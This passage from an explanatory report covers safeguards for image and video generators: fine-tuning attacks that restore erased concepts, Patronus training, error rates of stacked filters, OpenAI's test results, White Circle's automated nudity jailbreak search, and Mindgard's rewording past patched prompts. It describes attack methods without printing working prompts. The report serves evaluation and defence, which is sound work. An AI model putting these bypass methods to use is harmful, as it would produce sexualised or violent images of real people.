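Fine-tuning can quickly undo concept erasure. In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that the erasure method ESD lost its protection after about two steps of fine-tuning on unsafe images, and SafeGen, another erasure method, after about ten. Adversarial training against prompts doesn't solve this. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that models erased with methods built to resist adversarial prompts could still relearn the erased concepts through fine-tuning.

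*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated images could also bring erased concepts back by accident. A company that keeps its weights private still faces this risk if it sells fine-tuning as a service, as *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes. Such a company should retest each customer's model after training and keep its filters where customers can't change them.

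Patronus tries to make the weights themselves resist fine-tuning. It first retrains the decoder to produce a blank image from the latent of an unsafe picture and a normal image from any other. This moves the output filter into a part that the generator can't work without. Patronus then applies adversarial training to the decoder and the denoiser, but the adversary changes weights instead of prompts. In each round, it simulates $K$ steps of malicious fine-tuning from the current weights $\theta$, giving $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, and then updates $\theta$ to reduce

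$$\gamma\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta_k)+\lambda\,L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta).$$

The first term is small if the model still refuses unsafe content after each simulated step. The second term protects ordinary images. The method adjusts the weights $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as it runs.

Li, Pang and colleagues report that after 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, the model's images for unsafe prompts still had no recognisable content. That is a large improvement on two or ten steps, but it only increases the amount of training an attacker needs. ESD training usually takes 1,000 steps, so somebody with the resources to erase a concept could probably run more than 500 to restore it. The protection also makes sense only for a generator whose unprotected version was never public, since attackers can otherwise download that version, as they can with Stable Diffusion.

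### Combining dissimilar checks

An operator who controls the service can make several checks run on every request. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss $0.1\times0.1=1\%$. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the joint rate stays at 10%. For a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the joint rate is

$$0.1^2+\rho\times0.1\times0.9=0.01+0.09\,\rho .$$

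A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent filters.

Filters that make independent errors block more of ordinary users' harmless prompts. If each of two filters wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts and either can block a request, together they block almost 4%, compared with 2% if their errors were identical.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, argues for combining checks that rely on different mechanisms, because an attacker has to evade all of them. According to the paper, making a single detector 10% better on a fixed benchmark usually doesn't make it measurably harder to evade. An image service would get more variety from a prompt classifier, a detector that uses the denoiser's response and a classifier on the finished picture than from three text filters.

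Two filters whose errors are independent on stored prompts may not stay independent under an adaptive attack. An attacker who optimises against both filters searches for prompts that both miss, however rare those are in ordinary data. Multiplying their separately measured miss rates would then greatly overstate the protection. The operator has to attack the complete system, with every filter running and the same query limits that a real user would face.

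## What do commercial services use, and how well does it hold?

OpenAI tests its image services with all their filters running, and in its latest published results, between 1% and 2% of the prompts written to produce prohibited images succeeded. Outside researchers who searched for new prompts had considerably more success.

### The layers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two versions of an image generator, Sunburst and Flare, and its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers one that generates video with sound. The table lists the safeguards OpenAI describes in each card.

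| Layer | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Classifiers help remove explicit material; filtering reduces personal information | Classifiers help remove explicit material |
| Before generation | A language model checks the request; a multimodal model checks the text and any uploaded picture | Classifiers check text and pictures |
| After generation | The multimodal model checks the finished image | Classifiers and a multimodal model check frames, a description of the scene and an audio transcript |
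| Real people | Prompt and image checks against deepfakes | At launch, no public figures from text prompts, and other real people only if they had opted in |
| Accounts | Suspension for continuing misuse related to biological weapons | Penalties after automated and human review, with a chance to respond |

The multimodal model for Images 2.5 processes uploaded pictures together with the prompt, which should help with the harmless-looking pairs in SafeGen-Bench. For Sora 2, the filters can use the transcript to check speech, but not other sounds.

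OpenAI doesn't report adversarial training of the generator in either card, or in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). It uses adversarial prompts to improve the filters instead. For example, after outside testers tried to jailbreak Sora 2, the company adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. Filters are easier to update than a generator. The closest OpenAI comes to retraining the generator is in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing. The company trained the model for this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones.

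In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) describe Google's image service Nano Banana 2 as having a prompt classifier, an output filter and a generator trained to avoid prohibited content. A generator can be trained to do this without adversarial training.

Companies add further checks for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* and Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describe comparing files with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known illegal files, and running a classifier on uploads to find material that nobody has catalogued yet. Runway, a video service, permanently bans users who break its rule against this material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that people choosing such a classifier usually can't find out its error rates. OpenAI now lists a model card for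 its classifier on its *Deployment safety* page.

According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and planned to close the API, which other developers' software uses, on 24 September. OpenAI's image service has grown, and the company reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. It released Images 2.6, which has its own system card, on 4 November 2026.

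### What OpenAI's tests measured

For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce prohibited images. It let the generator make an image for each prompt, then measured which filters would have caught the result. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image broke the rules. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to get enough data.

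| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the output check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, the output check alone would have missed 87 of the prohibited images and the prompt check alone 156. Together they missed 27. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 20, so the two checks share few of their mistakes. In thinking mode, they missed 58 together, compared with the 56 expected if their errors were independent. This is good evidence for checking both the prompt and the picture, but it comes from a fixed set of prompts, not an adaptive attack.

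Thinking mode produced prohibited images less than a third as often, but the filters then caught a smaller share of them, so the final rates were almost equal. The model had probably already turned the most openly prohibited requests into harmless pictures, which left the filters with harder cases. Developers who make a generator safer therefore can't assume that the filters will still catch the same share of the remaining prohibited images.

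OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people, and any violation that the grader missed counted as safe.

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on a different set of adversarial prompts. An unsafe image would have reached the user for 1.09% of them with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The figure for Images 2.0 is nearly twice the 0.9% in its own card, presumably because the prompts changed.

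The proportion of requests the filters block depends heavily on the kind of content. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 90.4% of political prompts, and the filters blocked another 9.2%. For sexual prompts, it produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1%. The service seems to depend almost entirely on its filters against sexual content. The remaining 0.52% of sexual prompts appears to be a single image from 193 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

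OpenAI gives no false positive rate for either image generator's general safety filters. At 4 billion images a week, wrongly blocking 1% of requests would stop roughly 40 million images.

OpenAI published figures on how well Sora 2's output checks work. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model built to comply with every request, then measured how the checks handled the resulting videos.

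| Content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| The same, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

At the rates in the first row, if one clip in 1,000 contained prohibited nudity, only about 2.5% of the blocked clips would actually contain it. The harmless clips in this test may have been more borderline than ordinary ones, in which case the false positive rate would be lower in normal use.

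These detection rates are hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' tests of TrajShield, in which 90.7% of undisguised prompts produced unsafe video on Sora 2 without the defence. The two teams probably defined "unsafe" differently. OpenAI measured violations of its own policies, while Zou and colleagues used 14 research categories, and a service may deliberately allow some of the content those categories cover. Sora's API may also have had different filters from the app.

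### White Circle's tests

White Circle is an AI security company, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), so it has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail. Its researchers, Kharlapenko and colleagues, used an automated search to find prompts that would make commercial image generators produce nudity, and they judged success more carefully than most earlier studies.

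The researchers first labelled about 1,300 images as showing no or weak violation, a borderline case or an explicit violation, and counted only the explicit violations. Their agreement with one another on nudity was moderate, at 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote detailed criteria for an automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared its labels with their own. On images from DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI generator, Gemini recognised 70% of the explicit violations, and 67% of its flags were correct. NudeNet, an image detector common in earlier studies, recognised only 8% of the explicit violations.

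That last figure casts doubt on low ASRs measured with such detectors, at least for well-guarded services, where the violations that get through tend to be less obvious. Other judges overcounted successful attacks. When Kharlapenko and colleagues re-evaluated older attacks with published success rates of up to about 30%, the rates fell to nearly zero, so older methods may be less of a threat to commercial services than published results suggest.

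The search produced three images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one was explicit. For the preprint's main results, people reviewed the positives. If they reviewed only what Gemini had flagged, the true rates are somewhat higher than reported, because Gemini missed nearly a third of the violations from the OpenAI models.

In the preprint, the highest rate among DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 is 13%. White Circle later also tested newer models. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relays a report by Startup Fortune, gives rates for five models. The table lists these rates beside OpenAI's own results for sexual prompts, on the assumption that GPT-Image-2 is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0.

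| Model | White Circle: prompts that produced nudity | OpenAI: sexual prompts with an unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | – |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 2.07% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 1.04% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | – |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | – |

White Circle's rates come from prompts that a search had developed to defeat the safeguards, so they don't measure ordinary use. They are also percentages of prompts, not of images, so a rate of 7.8% with three images per prompt means that between 2.6% and 7.8% of the images were explicit.

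After the update from GPT-Image-2 to Flare, the rate halved in OpenAI's test but more than doubled in White Circle's. The fall in OpenAI's test appears to be from four images to two, so the test was too small to detect a moderate change in either direction. It also used the same stored prompts for both models, so it was unlikely to find weaknesses new to Flare.

Part of the rise in White Circle's figures could come from the judge's errors. EURweb reports that the judge's criteria were calibrated against human reviewers, but not whether people also checked the images from the newer models. If they didn't, some of the counted successes are false alarms. At the judge's precision for GPT-Image-2, Flare's rate would drop from 7.8% to about 5.3%, still above 3.3%. The same correction would lower Nano Banana 2.1's rate to about 11.6%, not far above its predecessor's 9.5%.

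The cause of the rise is unknown. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggests, without proof, that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that developers prioritised capability over safety. The first suggestion fits Miao and colleagues' expectation that risk would rise as generators improved. The filters may also have changed, and outsiders can't easily distinguish a change in the filters from a change in the model because they receive only the final result.

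When Watson reported on the findings, neither OpenAI nor Google had answered questions about them from the news site Ars Technica. White Circle told Ars Technica that it had shared its results with some AI laboratories through personal contacts. Its founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent tests because the companies that build these systems also evaluate them and set the standards.

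*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes OpenAI's free classifier for text and images, which gives developers a score for each category of harm. In one experiment in the preprint, Kharlapenko and colleagues put OpenAI's moderation around an open generator, FLUX.2-klein, and varied the score above which it blocked an image, a setting that any operator can change. With the threshold at 0.85, two older automated attacks produced explicit images in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts. At 0.05, neither attack succeeded, even when the researchers trained them against that threshold. Such a strict setting probably blocks many harmless images too.

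### Indirect requests and incomplete fixes

A filter that blocks plain requests for political images can still let many disguised ones through. Choi and Seo (2026) wrote 240 prompts for politically sensitive pictures of 36 public figures and tested them on OpenAI's GPT image models. The service blocked all the original prompts, but indirect versions succeeded in up to 86% of cases. A layered defence that they designed for this kind of attack reduced the rate to 11%. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5, unsafe political images got through for less than 1% of prompts. The two studies may have used different models and rules, but the size of the gap suggests that OpenAI's test set contained few disguises this effective.

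In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British security company, had got ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised images using a prompt with no prohibited content. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) and MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* both relay the report. Mindgard had slightly altered a popular joke prompt that left the subject of the picture open. A prompt classifier has little to detect in such a request. The output check should still have stopped the pictures, so it either missed them or applied a more lenient standard than Mindgard did.

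Mindgard reported the prompt to OpenAI in May and received only an automatic reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt" and that it combines automated systems with human review. Further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. OpenAI had also reported fixing an earlier method of making nude deepfakes of real people, but Mindgard then showed the BBC a new image made another way.

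Mindgard published no success rate, so it is unclear how often the filters failed. The case suggests that the first fix covered particular wordings and not the kind of image they produced. Such patches still have some value. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that prompts written by people often stop working on commercial services because developers block them, which forces attackers to keep finding new ones.

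### The EU ban

Some image models produce sexual images of real people without any jailbreak. The European organisation AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face the same direct request to undress a woman, and seven complied. It also set up editing pages that recorded requests without producing pictures. Of more than 1,000 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress somebody, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*. On such a page, about 60% of requests would be prohibited, so few of the requests that a reasonably accurate filter blocked would be false alarms.

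From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act prohibits two more kinds of AI system. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the first generates or manipulates realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The second generates child sexual abuse material. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The second prohibition allows a "without right" defence under national law, which leaves room for conduct that a member state authorises (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Violations carry the Act's highest tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

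According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban applies to a provider only if such material is the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, so not every jailbreak is a violation by the provider. Safeguards matter under this condition because they can make the outcome harder to reproduce. A model that undresses people on direct request seems to meet the condition easily. It is less clear whether a service meets it if a specialised search finds prompts that work some of the time. Once somebody has published a working prompt, though, the provider can hardly call the result unforeseeable, and an incomplete fix may leave it reproducible.

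White Circle's rates don't measure compliance with this ban, because its tests counted nudity in general rather than intimate images of identifiable people. An output classifier can't determine whether an image breaks the ban, because the picture doesn't show whether the person consented. A provider can block all intimate images of real people, or check consent before generation, as Sora 2 did for people's likenesses in general.
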